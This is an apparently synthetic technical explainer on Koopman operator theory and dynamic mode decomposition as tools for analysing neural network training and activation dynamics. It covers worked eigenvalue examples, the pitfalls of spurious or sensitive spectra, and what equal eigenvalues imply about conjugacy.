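# Koopman operator and dynamic mode decomposition methods for analysing neural network computation

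## What does it mean to describe a network by a linear operator?

The Koopman operator is a mathematical tool for studying systems that change over time. A system's state usually changes by a nonlinear rule, but the Koopman operator describes how measurements of the state change, and it is always linear. Dynamic mode decomposition (DMD) is a family of algorithms that estimate a finite matrix version of the operator from recorded data. Both came into use in ergodic theory and fluid mechanics long before anyone tried them on neural networks. A network is a dynamical system in more than one sense: training changes its weights step by step, a recurrent network updates its activations at each item of a sequence, and a deep network transforms a vector layer by layer.

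Linear operators are appealing partly because they have eigenvalues, which are numbers we can compare across networks. Two networks that start from different random weights have no obvious unit-by-unit correspondence, so comparing their weights directly reveals little. If the operators describing them have the same eigenvalues, the networks' dynamics may be equivalent. The strength of that inference depends on what the operator is and what its eigenvalues leave out.

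### States, observables and the operator

A discrete-time dynamical system consists of a set of possible states and a map F that sends each state to the next, so that x at step k+1 equals F(x at step k). The state is the list of numbers that the system updates, which for a network might be a million weights. An observable is any function g that assigns a number to a state: a single weight, the square of that weight, the training loss. The Koopman operator K turns an observable g into a new observable Kg by the rule

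(Kg)(x) = g(F(x)).

The value of Kg at x is the value of g after the system has run for one step from x. If g is the training loss, Kg maps any setting of the weights to the loss after one more update.

Linearity takes one line. For observables g₁ and g₂ and numbers a and b,

K(a g₁ + b g₂)(x) = a g₁(F(x)) + b g₂(F(x)) = a (Kg₁)(x) + b (Kg₂)(x).

The Koopman operator is linear however nonlinear F is. *Modern Koopman Theory for Dynamical Systems* (Brunton, Budišić and colleagues, 2021) explains that the method replaces a finite list of state variables with an infinite-dimensional space of functions, and that the choice of which functions to include can change the operator's properties. Linearizing a nonlinear system usually means approximating it near one point, and the approximation gets worse further from that point. The Koopman operator involves no approximation until someone tries to write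 it as a finite matrix.

### Eigenvalues, eigenfunctions and modes

An eigenfunction is an observable φ that the operator only multiplies by a number λ, its eigenvalue, so φ(F(x)) = λφ(x). After k steps from a starting state x₀, the value of φ is therefore λᵏφ(x₀).

Eigenvalues can be complex even when the system is real. An eigenvalue λ = r·exp(iθ) multiplies its contribution by rᵏ·exp(ikθ) after k steps. The contribution decays if the modulus r is below 1, grows if it is above 1, and keeps its size if it is exactly 1. The angle θ is the rotation per step, so a full cycle takes 2π/θ steps. For example, an eigenvalue with modulus 0.9 and an angle of 45 degrees describes an oscillation that repeats every eight steps and shrinks to about 43 per cent of its size in each cycle. A positive real eigenvalue produces no rotation, and a negative one changes the sign at every step. The constant function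 is an eigenfunction of every system, with eigenvalue 1, so any two systems share that eigenvalue whatever their dynamics.

Usually one records many measurements at once, say the activations of all the units in a layer. Stack them into a vector **g**(x) and suppose that each entry is a weighted sum of eigenfunctions. Collecting the weights that belong to one eigenfunction φⱼ gives a vector **v**ⱼ, the mode, and the recording after k steps is

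**g**(xₖ) = Σⱼ λⱼᵏ φⱼ(x₀) **v**ⱼ.

The eigenvalue sets how each term changes over time, the eigenfunction's value at the start sets how much of the term is present, and the mode gives its pattern across the recorded units. Each mode belongs to an eigenfunction rather than an eigenvalue because two different eigenfunctions can share one eigenvalue, as *Applied Koopmanism* (2012) points out. Mezić, Cortés and colleagues (2026) note in *Koopman operator theory* that the eigenvalues and eigenfunctions belong to the operator, while the modes depend on what one chose to measure. This matters for comparing networks, since a network with 10 hidden units and one with 40 have modes of different lengths, but their eigenvalues lie in the same complex plane.

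The expansion is not always available, because chaotic systems can have a continuous spectrum, which adds an integral that a list of eigenvalues cannot represent. In *Identifying Equivalent Training Dynamics*, Redman, Bello-Rivas and colleagues (2023) set this case aside for network training, on the reasonable assumption that a useful training algorithm probably has to avoid chaos.

### A worked example

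Take a state of two numbers that changes by the rule

x₁ → 0.9 x₁
x₂ → 0.5 x₂ + 0.31 x₁².

This map belongs to a family of polynomial maps in *Koopman invariant subspaces and finite linear representations of nonlinear dynamical systems* (2015). Its squared term makes it nonlinear. It sends (1, 0) to (0.9, 0.31) and (2, 0) to (1.8, 1.24). Doubling the starting point quadruples the second entry, whereas any 2 × 2 matrix would double it.

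Now follow three observables instead of two: x₁, x₂ and x₁². The first two change as above, and the square goes to (0.9 x₁)² = 0.81 x₁². Every result is a weighted sum of the same three observables, so the set is closed under the dynamics. The weighted sums of such a set form an invariant subspace, and on it the Koopman operator is exactly a finite matrix. Here the matrix that advances the column (x₁, x₂, x₁²) by one step has rows

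(0.9, 0, 0)
(0, 0.5, 0.31)
(0, 0, 0.81).

It has zeros below the diagonal, so its eigenvalues are the diagonal entries 0.9, 0.5 and 0.81.

Two of the eigenfunctions are x₁, with eigenvalue 0.9, and x₁², with eigenvalue 0.81. We can look for another, with eigenvalue 0.5, of the form x₂ − c x₁², where c is an unknown constant. One step turns it into 0.5 x₂ + (0.31 − 0.81c) x₁². For this to equal 0.5 (x₂ − c x₁²), the constant must satisfy 0.31 = 0.31c, so c = 1 and the eigenfunction is x₂ − x₁². It measures the height of the state above the parabola x₂ = x₁². That height halves at every step, so trajectories approach the parabola quickly and then move along it more slowly to the origin.

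| Eigenfunction | Eigenvalue | Steps to halve | Mode in (x₁, x₂) |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 0.9 | 6.6 | (1, 0) |
| x₂ − x₁² | 0.5 | 1 | (0, 1) |
| x₁² | 0.81 | 3.3 | (0, 1) |

Since x₂ is the sum of the last two eigenfunctions, the mode expansion gives its value at every future step. Starting from (1, 0), x₂ equals 0.81ᵏ − 0.5ᵏ after k steps, which gives 0, 0.31, 0.4061, 0.4064, 0.368 and so on towards zero. It rises for three steps, although every eigenvalue is below 1, because the negative term decays faster than the positive one. Starting from (1, 1), which lies on the parabola, x₂ falls from the first step. The eigenvalues are the same in both cases, so they don't determine on their own whether x₂ rises before it decays.

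A set of observables can easily stop being closed. Removing x₁² from this one is enough, because the next value of x₂ depends on it. Mezić and colleagues study a similar map in which x₁ is again multiplied by 0.9 but the rule for x₂ includes a sine. For that map, the observables 1, x₁ and x₁² are exactly closed. Adding x₂ introduces a worst-case relative error of 4.8 per cent in predicting one step of an observable in the set, and adding x₂² as well raises it to 82.3 per cent. A longer list of observables can therefore make the model worse. Nobody can find a closed set for a real network by inspection, and published eigenvalues of networks are in practice eigenvalues of an approximating matrix fitted to data.

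### Why eigenvalues come in families

The eigenvalue 0.81 is the square of 0.9, and this is no accident. If φ₁ and φ₂ are eigenfunctions with eigenvalues λ₁ and λ₂, then one step takes their product to

φ₁(F(x)) φ₂(F(x)) = λ₁λ₂ φ₁(x) φ₂(x),

so the product is an eigenfunction too, provided the chosen function space contains it, and its eigenvalue is λ₁λ₂. In the example x₁(x₂ − x₁²) has eigenvalue 0.45 and (x₂ − x₁²)² has 0.25. Every number of the form 0.9ᵐ · 0.5ⁿ, with m and n whole numbers from zero up, is an eigenvalue of this two-variable system.

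This complicates any comparison of spectra. One analyst might measure x₁, x₂ and x₁² and obtain 0.9, 0.81 and 0.5. Another might measure x₁, x₂ − x₁² and the product of the two, and obtain 0.9, 0.5 and 0.45. Both lists are correct for the same system, but the smallest total difference under any one-to-one matching is 0.36, all of it due to the choice of observables. Comparing spectra can also overstate similarity, because a long list of matching eigenvalues may contain only one or two independent agreements, with the rest following by multiplication.

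### From mechanics to neural networks

Bernard Koopman introduced the operator in 1931 for Hamiltonian systems, the energy-conserving systems of classical mechanics. In 1932 he and John von Neumann extended the theory to continuous spectra. According to Brunton and colleagues, the 1931 paper was central to the proofs of the ergodic theorem, which relates averages over time to averages over states. The modern applied literature dates largely from 2005, when Igor Mezić introduced the mode decomposition given above. He and his collaborators also extended the theory to systems that lose energy. In 2009 Rowley, Mezić and colleagues used the operator's spectrum to analyse a simulated jet of fluid entering a crossflow. They also connected the theory to DMD, which Peter Schmid had developed for fluid data and would publish in full in 2010. This connection gave people a reason to apply DMD's linear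 fit to nonlinear flows.

Work on networks followed about a decade later. *Dynamical Systems and Neural Networks* (Dogra, April 2020) treats the training iteration as time and the loss as an observable of the weights. It also proposes the reverse, with the components of the loss as the state and a single weight as the observable. This is harder to justify, because an observable must be a function of the state, and networks with quite different weights can have identical losses, so the losses do not generally determine any one weight. *Applications of Koopman Mode Analysis to Neural Networks* (Manojlović, Fonoberova and colleagues, June 2020) treats one epoch, a full pass through the training data, as one application of the map.

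### Three meanings of time

The formula λᵏ has a clear meaning only if the same map F acts at every step, which depends on what counts as time.

For a **training step**, the state is the full list of weights w, and F is one update by the optimiser. For plain gradient descent on the whole training set, F(w) = w − η∇L(w), where L is the loss and η the learning rate. This map is fixed if the learning rate is constant, but a learning-rate schedule changes it during training. An optimiser with momentum also uses running averages of past gradients, so the state has to include those averages as well as the weights. Stochastic gradient descent draws a random batch of examples for each update, which makes the next state random. For random systems, Mezić and colleagues define Kg at x as the average of g over the possible next states. The operator K is still linear, and Redman and colleagues rely on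 it when they interpret the spectrum of a stochastic training run as a description of its average dynamics.

When each step is a **sequence step**, the trained weights are fixed, the state is the activation vector of a recurrent network, and F computes the next activation vector from the current one. F stays the same as long as the input is constant, for instance while the network runs without input or holds a memory through a delay. When the input varies, F changes with it. The analyst then has to include the input explicitly in the model or accept an operator that averages over the inputs in the recording.

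When depth is treated as time, the state is the hidden vector at a given layer, and F is the next layer's computation. In a transformer, the architecture behind current language models, attention mixes information between positions in the text, so the complete state is the set of hidden vectors at all positions. Unless a network applies one block repeatedly, its layers have separate weights, so F changes from step to step. Each layer then has its own Koopman operator, and the whole network corresponds to a product of different operators rather than a power of a single operator. The eigenvalues of such a product have no general relation to those of its factors. Fitting a single matrix across all layers assumes that the layers act alike, which the data may not support.

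### Sameness up to relabelling

Comparing two networks requires a definition of "same dynamics", and dynamical systems theory has a standard one. Let f and g be the maps of two systems (g is now a map, not an observable). They are conjugate if there is an invertible relabelling of states, h, such that

h(f(x)) = g(h(x)) for every state x.

Taking a step and then relabelling gives the same result as relabelling and then taking a step, so h maps whole trajectories of one system onto trajectories of the other. Redman and colleagues use topological conjugacy, which requires h and its inverse to be continuous. Stricter definitions require h to be smooth, or even linear, so fewer pairs of systems count as the same.

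The worked example is conjugate to a linear system through the change of coordinates h(x₁, x₂) = (x₁, x₂ − x₁²), whose inverse is (u₁, u₂) → (u₁, u₂ + u₁²). In the new coordinates, the map is u₁ → 0.9 u₁ and u₂ → 0.5 u₂. *Extended Dynamic Mode Decomposition with Learned Koopman Eigenfunctions for Prediction and Control* (2019) uses a smooth change of coordinates in this way to find the eigenfunctions of the continuous-time counterpart.

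Conjugacy is useful for comparing networks because the order of hidden units is arbitrary. If two units in a layer are swapped, along with their incoming and outgoing weights, the network computes exactly the same function from a different point in weight space, and gradient descent from there follows the swapped path. Comparing the weights directly would show two separate trajectories, but under conjugacy they are equivalent, with the permutation as h. Redman and colleagues argue that comparing loss curves is no substitute, since a different initialisation or number of units can change the loss without changing the kind of dynamics. They also observe that permuting the state variables leaves the Koopman eigenvalues unchanged, and they extend the point to other symmetries of networks, such as scaling one linear layer up and the next one down. Rewriting a recorded trajectory in rescaled coordinates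 does preserve the eigenvalues, but two networks related by rescaling can train differently even though they start out computing the same function. Ordinary gradient descent from rescaled weights does not generally follow the rescaled path, because the gradients scale the opposite way from the weights.

Conjugacy also limits how much of training a linear system can represent. A conjugacy matches fixed points with fixed points, and a linear map's fixed points are either the origin alone or a whole line, plane or larger subspace. No continuous, invertible change of coordinates can therefore make a system with several isolated fixed points linear everywhere, as Brunton and colleagues note for an oscillator with three. Minima of the loss are fixed points of gradient descent, and permuting the network's units at one minimum usually produces another. Where those minima are isolated, training as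 a whole is not conjugate to any linear system, and a linear equivalent can exist at most within the basin of a single minimum.

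## How are the operator's eigenvalues estimated from data?

DMD estimates eigenvalues by regression. It finds the matrix that best maps each recorded snapshot to the next, then computes that matrix's eigenvalues. The calculation takes a few lines of code, but it always produces eigenvalues, even from data with no dynamics, so most of the difficulty is in deciding which ones to trust.

### The DMD algorithm

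Suppose a recording holds m + 1 snapshots, each a column of n numbers. Put the first m side by side in a matrix X and the last m in a matrix Y, so that each column of Y is the successor of the matching column of X:

X = [x₀ x₁ … xₘ₋₁], Y = [x₁ x₂ … xₘ].

DMD looks for the n × n matrix A that minimises the squared error ‖Y − AX‖², summed over all entries. The solution is A = YX⁺, where X⁺ is the pseudoinverse, a generalised inverse that exists even when X is not square. For a network with a million weights A would have a trillion entries, so the standard algorithm never forms it:

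1. Compute the singular value decomposition X = UΣV*. The columns of U are orthogonal directions in state space, and the diagonal entries of Σ, the singular values, measure how strongly the data vary along each. Keep the r largest and drop the rest.
2. Form the reduced matrix Ã = U*YVΣ⁻¹. It has only r rows and r columns, and it describes how A acts within the directions kept.
3. Solve Ãw = λw. Each λ is a DMD eigenvalue.
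4. Turn each w back into a pattern over the n recorded quantities, the mode **v** = YVΣ⁻¹w / λ.

This is the "exact DMD" that Tu, Rowley and colleagues (2013) set out in *On Dynamic Mode Decomposition*. The earlier version used Uw as the mode, which changes the modes but not the eigenvalues. If step 1 drops no nonzero singular value, the procedure finds every nonzero eigenvalue of A. *Parametric Dynamic Mode Decomposition for nonlinear parametric dynamical systems* (2023) points out that, with truncation, the modes are no longer eigenvectors of the full matrix.

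Shuffling the column pairs leaves A unchanged, so one fit can combine several runs or use pairs sampled at wide intervals. Tu and colleagues tested wide intervals on a simulated flow past a cylinder, keeping one adjacent pair in every ten. With 90 per cent less data, the frequencies and growth rates of the two strongest modes barely changed, and those of the weaker modes changed by less than 10 per cent. For network training, this means saving pairs of consecutive checkpoints at wide intervals rather than saving every checkpoint.

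### One system, several spectra

The polynomial example from the previous section, with x₁ → 0.9 x₁ and x₂ → 0.5 x₂ + 0.31 x₁², is a convenient test because we know its eigenvalues. From (1, 0) the first three states are (1, 0), (0.9, 0.31) and (0.81, 0.4061). The matrix that maps the first to the second and the second to the third has rows (0.9, 0) and (0.31, 0.41), so DMD returns 0.9 and 0.41. From (1, 1) the states are (1, 1), (0.9, 0.81) and (0.81, 0.6561), and DMD returns 0.9 and 0.81. Other choices give other answers:

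| Recorded states | Observables | Eigenvalues returned |
|---|---|---|
| 3 from (1, 0) | x₁, x₂ | 0.9, 0.41 |
| 4 from (1, 0) | x₁, x₂ | 0.9, 0.39 |
| 3 from (1, 1) | x₁, x₂ | 0.9, 0.81 |
| 4 from (1, 1) | x₁, x₂, x₁² | 0.9, 0.81, 0 |
| 4 from (1, 0) | x₁, x₂, x₁² | 0.9, 0.5, 0.81 |
| 4 from (1, 0) | x₂ now and one step later | 0.5, 0.81 |

Every row uses the same system. The value 0.9 appears whenever x₁ is among the observables, because x₁ evolves linearly on its own. The value 0.41, which is not an eigenvalue of the system, appears because x₁² is missing from the observables. The regression uses x₁ in its place, so the second eigenvalue comes out as 0.81 + 0.5 − 0.9. Adding a fourth state to the data moves this estimate to 0.39, further from the true 0.5, so more data alone doesn't help.

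The runs from (1, 1) stay on the parabola x₂ = x₁², where the eigenfunction x₂ − x₁² is zero, so no amount of data from that starting point can reveal the eigenvalue 0.5, whatever the dictionary. A training run likewise shows only the parts of the dynamics that its initial weights set in motion.

### Choosing other observables

In extended DMD, which Williams, Kevrekidis and Rowley published in 2015, the analyst chooses a dictionary of N observables ψ₁, …, ψ_N, evaluates them at each snapshot, stacks the values in a column Ψ(x), and runs the same regression on Ψ(x) instead of x. A row vector w with wA = λw then gives an approximate eigenfunction φ(x) = wΨ(x). Plain DMD is the special case in which the dictionary is the list of state variables.

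As the number of suitably sampled snapshots grows, the fitted matrix approaches the Koopman operator's projection onto the dictionary, which advances each observable one step and discards whatever then falls outside the dictionary's span. A richer dictionary discards less, and predictions for a fixed observable approach the true values, but the estimated eigenvalues may not. Colbrook, Drmač and Horning (2025), in *An Introductory Guide to Koopman Learning*, stress that this convergence doesn't carry over to the spectrum, and they describe choosing a dictionary as "often more art than science". Godara, Tay and Mattar (2026), in *Beyond DSA*, fit the same one-dimensional maps with two dictionaries, one of sines and cosines and one of Legendre polynomials, to separate differences due to the observables from differences in the dynamics.

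Dictionaries also get large very quickly. There are about 10³⁰ monomials of degree up to 20 in 256 variables, and 256 is a small hidden layer by current standards. Kernel DMD avoids listing them because it needs only inner products between the dictionary's values at pairs of snapshots, which a kernel function computes directly. In one variable, for example, (xx′ + 1)² equals the inner product of (1, √2x, x²) and (1, √2x′, x′²). With M snapshot pairs, the analyst estimates the eigenvalues from two M × M tables of kernel values, one comparing the snapshots with each other and one comparing their successors with the snapshots. This takes on the order of nM² operations for n-dimensional states (Colbrook, 2024, *Another look at Residual Dynamic Mode Decomposition*). Choosing a kernel still means choosing a dictionary, and different kernels generally give different eigenfunctions.

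### Using the past as an observable

Sometimes the missing observables are earlier or later values of the ones already recorded. Tu and colleagues give the example of a standing wave, a fixed pattern **q** multiplied by cos(kθ) at step k. All its snapshots lie along one direction, so plain DMD has a 1 × 1 reduced matrix and a single real eigenvalue. It reports growth or decay for a signal that plainly oscillates. Adding each snapshot's successor to the column fixes this, because

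cos((k+2)θ) = 2 cos θ · cos((k+1)θ) − cos(kθ).

Each value is a linear function of the previous two, so the fit returns the correct pair exp(±iθ). In the polynomial example, the same method recovers 0.5 and 0.81 from x₂ alone, but not 0.9, because x₂ has no component with that eigenvalue.

With more delays, the stacked data form a Hankel matrix, whose entries repeat along the rising diagonals, and the method is called Hankel DMD. Arbabi and Mezić proved in *Ergodic theory, Dynamic Mode Decomposition and Computation of Spectral Properties* (2016) that DMD converges to a finite-dimensional version of the Koopman operator for ergodic systems, in which a long trajectory samples all the states that matter. The result requires the observable to lie in a finite-dimensional invariant subspace. Colbrook and colleagues complain that papers citing it often take this for granted. When no such subspace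 exists and one observable supplies all the delays, a fit with a fixed number of delays puts every eigenvalue strictly inside the unit circle, even with unlimited data, and so wrongly describes the system as decaying.

These theorems suit a recurrent network that keeps running on steady input better than they suit training, because a training run that descends to a minimum passes through most of its states only once.

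### Systems with inputs

For a recurrent network whose input varies, DMD with control fits two matrices,

xₖ₊₁ ≈ Axₖ + Buₖ,

where uₖ is the input at step k. In practice one stacks the inputs under the snapshots in X, solves the same least-squares problem, and takes the eigenvalues of A. This separates the network's own dynamics from the drive only if the inputs vary independently of the state. Take a one-dimensional system x → 0.5x + u and suppose that the input happens to equal 0.4x at every step. The state then shrinks by a factor of 0.9 each time. A fit without the input returns 0.9. A fit with it can't decide, because any a and b with a + 0.4b = 0.9 reproduce the data perfectly, and the pseudoinverse settles on a ≈ 0.78. Neither is 0.5. A language model that reads its own output is in a similar position, since its inputs depend on its earlier states.

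### Testing an eigenvalue

An eigenvalue is spurious if the fitted matrix has it but the operator doesn't. Colbrook and colleagues fitted the undamped Duffing oscillator, a particle moving in a double-well potential, using 20,000 snapshot pairs and a dictionary of 50 bump-shaped functions. The system loses no energy and the operator's spectrum is the unit circle, yet most of the 50 computed eigenvalues were spurious. They report that the problem persists as the dictionary grows.

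Residual DMD, which Colbrook and Townsend developed, checks the eigenvalues one at a time. For a candidate eigenfunction φ with eigenvalue λ, and snapshot pairs (xⱼ, yⱼ), it computes

residual² = Σⱼ |φ(yⱼ) − λφ(xⱼ)|² / Σⱼ |φ(xⱼ)|².

If φ is an eigenfunction, every term in the numerator is zero. The formula doesn't project φ(yⱼ) back onto the dictionary, so with enough data it measures the error against the true operator. The analyst discards candidates whose residual exceeds a threshold. The test can't recover eigenvalues that the dictionary missed.

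The polynomial example shows why residuals should be checked on data not used for the fit. The candidate eigenfunction for the eigenvalue 0.41 is roughly x₂ − 0.63 x₁. Its residual is exactly zero on the two pairs used for the fit but about 0.10 on the next pair along the same trajectory, where x₁, with eigenvalue 0.9, still has a residual of zero. *Residual Dynamic Mode Decomposition* (2022) does this check for a cylinder wake, using 500 snapshots to build the dictionary and 1,000 more, from about 40 vortex-shedding periods later, to compute the residuals. A linear and a nonlinear dictionary gave very different results for the twentieth mode. Comparing the two lists of eigenvalues would not have shown which result to trust, but the residuals supported the nonlinear one.

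### More dimensions than snapshots

Weight trajectories almost always have far more coordinates than time points. For example, 101 checkpoints of a network with a million weights give 100 consecutive pairs, which impose 10⁸ equations on the 10¹² unknown entries of A. Tu and colleagues prove that if the columns of X are linearly independent, some A satisfies AX = Y exactly, however nonlinear the system that produced the data, so a perfect fit is not evidence of linear dynamics. DMD picks the solution with the smallest sum of squared entries, which maps every direction orthogonal to the snapshots in X to zero.

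It's worth seeing what the eigenvalues are in this case. For a single sequence, A has to map each snapshot to the next, and all that remains to be found within their span is how the last snapshot relates to the earlier ones. Let c₀, …, cₘ₋₁ be the coefficients of the weighted sum of x₀, …, xₘ₋₁ that comes closest to xₘ. Without truncation, the DMD eigenvalues are the roots of

λᵐ = c₀ + c₁λ + … + cₘ₋₁λᵐ⁻¹.

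If the checkpoints are replaced with 101 vectors of independent random numbers, each coefficient is only about 0.001 in size, because random vectors in a million dimensions are nearly orthogonal. The product of the 100 roots has modulus |c₀|, so their typical modulus is about 0.001 to the power 1/100, or 0.93. Their angles are spread roughly evenly around the circle. On a plot, the roots look like many slowly decaying oscillations, and a second batch of random numbers would produce a very similar plot.

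Colbrook shows that when the snapshots don't outnumber the dimensions, the residual computed on the fitting data vanishes for every eigenvalue, so it can't identify spurious ones. The same happens in kernel DMD, where the implicit dictionary is usually larger than the dataset. One remedy is to compute the residual on held-out data. Colbrook's alternative needs no second dataset. It measures the distance between A**z** and λ**z**, where **z** = Uw, including any part of A**z** outside the span of the snapshots in X. For the random vectors, this distance is about 0.37 for an eigenvalue of modulus 0.93, so the eigenvalue clearly fails the test.

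Colbrook and colleagues apply the same check to a simulated channel flow with known linear dynamics. Of the 26 eigenvalues DMD returned, only three had residuals below 10⁻⁶ and seven had residuals below 10⁻⁵. They call using all the computed pairs "a common mistake in the published DMD literature". Passing this check is weaker evidence than a small residual on new data, because the check compares the vector with the fitted matrix rather than with the Koopman operator.

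### Rank, delays and noise

Truncation prevents the automatic perfect fit, but it requires choosing how many singular values to keep. In *Extracting spatial-temporal coherent patterns in large-scale neural recordings using dynamic mode decomposition*, Brunton, Johnson and colleagues (2014) kept enough to cover 95 per cent of the variance in recordings from the human brain. This gave 40 modes for 300-millisecond windows of 60 samples. They also stacked delayed copies of the data until the rows outnumbered the snapshots by more than two to one, so only truncation kept their fit from being exact. They warn that the eigenvalues at low rank are not a subset of those at full rank.

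The two-variable example also shows that variance is a poor guide to which directions matter for the dynamics. In the run from (1, 1), the first singular direction holds 99.9 per cent of the squared size of X, so a 95 per cent rule would keep only that direction. DMD then returns a single value, 0.857, which is a blend of the eigenvalues 0.9 and 0.81. It is safest to repeat the analysis over a range of ranks and delays and see which eigenvalues change little.

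Noise affects the estimate differently depending on where it enters. If the recording adds independent errors to each measurement, the errors in X bias the fit. For a single variable with eigenvalue λ, signal variance s² and error variance σ², the expected slope for a long recording is

λ · s² / (s² + σ²).

If measurement noise has a tenth of the signal's variance, an eigenvalue of 0.9 is estimated as about 0.82. Collecting more snapshots makes the estimate more precise but doesn't remove this bias. The problem affects brain recordings, but mostly not weights and activations read directly from a computer's memory.

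In stochastic gradient descent, by contrast, the noise is part of the dynamics. Tu and colleagues test a one-variable example of such dynamics, in which the state halves at each step and random noise is then added. From one trajectory, DMD estimates the eigenvalue as 0.55 instead of 0.5. With this kind of noise, longer or repeated recordings do improve the estimate. In measurements of a turbulent wake, combining five experimental runs sharpened the peaks in the spectrum and revealed a fourth frequency that was not visible in a single run.

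### Sensitive eigenvalues

Even a correct method with good data can return unreliable eigenvalues if the matrix is non-normal, meaning that its eigenvectors can't be chosen orthogonal. For a normal matrix, an error of size ε moves each eigenvalue by at most ε. Non-normal matrices offer no such guarantee. Take the matrix with rows

(0.9, 100)
(0, 0.9).

The matrix [[0.9, 100], [0, 0.9]] has only one eigenvalue, 0.9. If we replace the zero with a small number δ, the eigenvalues become 0.9 ± √(100δ). With δ = 0.0001 they are 0.8 and 1.0, so a change one millionth the size of the largest entry turns a decaying system into one with a component that never dies out. With δ = −0.0001 they are 0.9 ± 0.1i, and the system appears to oscillate.

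The residual test doesn't detect this. The vector (1, 0.001) satisfies the eigenvalue equation of the original matrix for λ = 1.0 with a relative error of about 0.0001, although the nearest true eigenvalue is 0.1 away. A small residual bounds the distance to the spectrum only for normal operators. For non-normal operators, Colbrook and colleagues recommend computing the pseudospectrum, the set of all values that a perturbation of size at most ε could turn into eigenvalues. If that set is a small disc around each eigenvalue, the eigenvalues are trustworthy at that error level. If it is a large region, two fits to the same network could give eigenvalues anywhere in it.

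Non-normality also affects short-term behaviour. If this system starts from (0, 1), its first coordinate after k steps is 100k · 0.9ᵏ⁻¹, which climbs to about 387 around step ten before it decays. A diagonal matrix with 0.9 in both places has the same eigenvalues but produces no growth.

This sensitivity depends partly on units. Multiplying the second coordinate by 100 reduces the large entry to 1, which leaves the eigenvalues unchanged but makes them much less sensitive to errors of a fixed size in the matrix. Layers of a network can differ greatly in scale, so the stability of the spectrum depends partly on how the analyst normalises the data.

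### Measuring the distance between two spectra

Two fits never return exactly the same eigenvalues, so a comparison needs a measure of how far apart they are. The usual one pairs each eigenvalue in one list with a partner in the other and looks for the cheapest pairing. For lists λ₁, …, λₙ and μ₁, …, μₙ,

W = min over π of (1/n) Σᵢ |λᵢ − μ_π(i)|,

where π runs over all one-to-one matchings. This is the Wasserstein distance (of order one) between the two lists if every eigenvalue has weight 1/n. It is the least work needed to turn one distribution into the other, counting work as weight times distance moved. Redman and colleagues compute it with a standard assignment algorithm. When the lists differ in length, the weights have to split, with part of one eigenvalue going to one partner and part to another.

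The measure gives awkward results for the table above. The plain DMD spectra from (1, 0) and (1, 1) are 0.2 apart, though they come from the same system. A different system, x₁ → 0.9 x₁ and x₂ → 0.75 x₂, has the spectrum {0.9, 0.75}, which is only 0.03 from the spectrum from (1, 1). Adding x₁² to the dictionary gives {0.9, 0.81, 0.5}, which is about 0.12 from {0.9, 0.81} even though it contains both values.

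The distance also weights all parts of the complex plane equally, but near the unit circle, where the slow parts of training lie, eigenvalues that are very close together can have very different timescales. Eigenvalues of 0.99 and 0.999 are only 0.009 apart, yet a signal halves in 69 steps under the first and 693 under the second.

A distance of 0.03 or 0.2 is hard to interpret without a null distribution, meaning the distances expected when nothing of interest differs. Redman and colleagues build one by pooling the eigenvalues from two conditions, shuffling them between the conditions at random, recomputing the distance, and repeating. They tried this on online mirror descent and online gradient descent, two optimisation algorithms with a known conjugacy. In 25 per cent of shuffles the distance was at least as large as the real one, so the difference was not significant. When they compared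 either algorithm with the bisection method, which is conjugate to neither, no shuffle produced a distance as large as the real one.

The second result is stronger, because failing to find a difference doesn't prove equivalence, especially with only a few eigenvalues to shuffle. The shuffle also treats eigenvalues as interchangeable draws, although complex ones come in conjugate pairs and others are products of each other. For networks, a more direct null comes from training several seed replicas (networks that differ only in their random initialisation), fitting each with the same dictionary, rank and delays, and recording the distances among them. A difference between two architectures or two learning rates then counts only if it exceeds the spread among replicas. An unusually small distance needs a baseline too, since two batches of pure noise can give nearly the same ring of eigenvalues.

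## When do equal eigenvalues mean equivalent dynamics?

Even without estimation error, exactly equal eigenvalues would prove that two networks are conjugate for some kinds of system but would prove very little for others. Some conjugate systems also have different DMD eigenvalues. The relationship between eigenvalues and conjugacy depends on how smooth a relabelling we require and on which observables the operator acts on.

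### What a relabelling preserves

Let h be a conjugacy between two maps f and g, so that h(f(x)) = g(h(x)), and let φ be an eigenfunction for g with eigenvalue λ. Then

φ(h(f(x))) = φ(g(h(x))) = λφ(h(x)),

so the composite observable φ(h(x)) is an eigenfunction for f with the same eigenvalue. It seems to follow that conjugate systems always share their eigenvalues. But a Koopman operator acts on a chosen space of observables, and the composite may fall outside that space. If φ is smooth and h has a kink, φ(h(x)) will usually have a kink too.

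For this reason, Mezić (2017), in *Spectrum of the Koopman Operator, Spectral Expansions in Functional Spaces*, requires h and its inverse to have two continuous derivatives. Eigenfunctions with two continuous derivatives then carry over from one system to the other with the same eigenvalues.

A linear conjugacy is an invertible matrix. A smooth conjugacy and its inverse have continuous derivatives, up to first order for C¹ and second order for C². A topological conjugacy and its inverse only have to be continuous.

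### Linear systems

For two linear maps x → Ax and y → By, a linear conjugacy is a matrix H with HA = BH, or A = H⁻¹BH. Such matrices are called similar. Redman and colleagues state that H exists if and only if A and B have the same eigenvalues. That is correct when the eigenvalues are all distinct, but repeated eigenvalues can break it. Compare

(0.9, 1; 0, 0.9) and (0.9, 0; 0, 0.9),

where the semicolon separates the rows. Both have the eigenvalue 0.9 twice. The second is 0.9 times the identity, and H⁻¹(0.9 I)H = 0.9 I for every H, so it is similar only to itself.

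The missing condition concerns Jordan structure. A change of basis can turn any square matrix into blocks, each with one eigenvalue along its diagonal and 1s just above it. Two matrices are similar exactly when they have the same blocks. The first matrix above is a single block of size two, and the second is two blocks of size one. In the first system, x₂ is an eigenfunction, but each step replaces x₁ with 0.9x₁ + x₂. After k steps, x₁ therefore contains the term k·0.9ᵏ⁻¹x₂, which no sum of pure powers of 0.9 can reproduce. Mezić calls observables like x₁ generalised eigenfunctions and shows that conjugacy preserves them as well as ordinary eigenfunctions.

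The problem remains when eigenvalues are distinct, as fitted eigenvalues almost always are. Changing the lower 0.9 in the first matrix to 0.901 makes its eigenvalues distinct, so the matrix becomes similar to a diagonal one, but it is still non-normal and keeps the temporary growth that the diagonal one can't produce. The matrix H that connects the two has to stretch some directions about a thousand times more than others. Linear conjugacy doesn't limit this stretching, so we can't use it to determine whether two networks amplify a disturbance by similar amounts.

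### Smooth conjugacy at a fixed point

Near a fixed point, a smooth relabelling acts like a linear one. Let f(p) = p and let q = h(p), which is then a fixed point of g. Differentiating h(f(x)) = g(h(x)) at p with the chain rule gives

Dh(p) Df(p) = Dg(q) Dh(p).

Here Df(p) is the Jacobian, the matrix of partial derivatives that describes how f transforms small displacements from p. Because h has a differentiable inverse, Dh(p) is invertible, so the two Jacobians are similar and have the same eigenvalues and Jordan structure.

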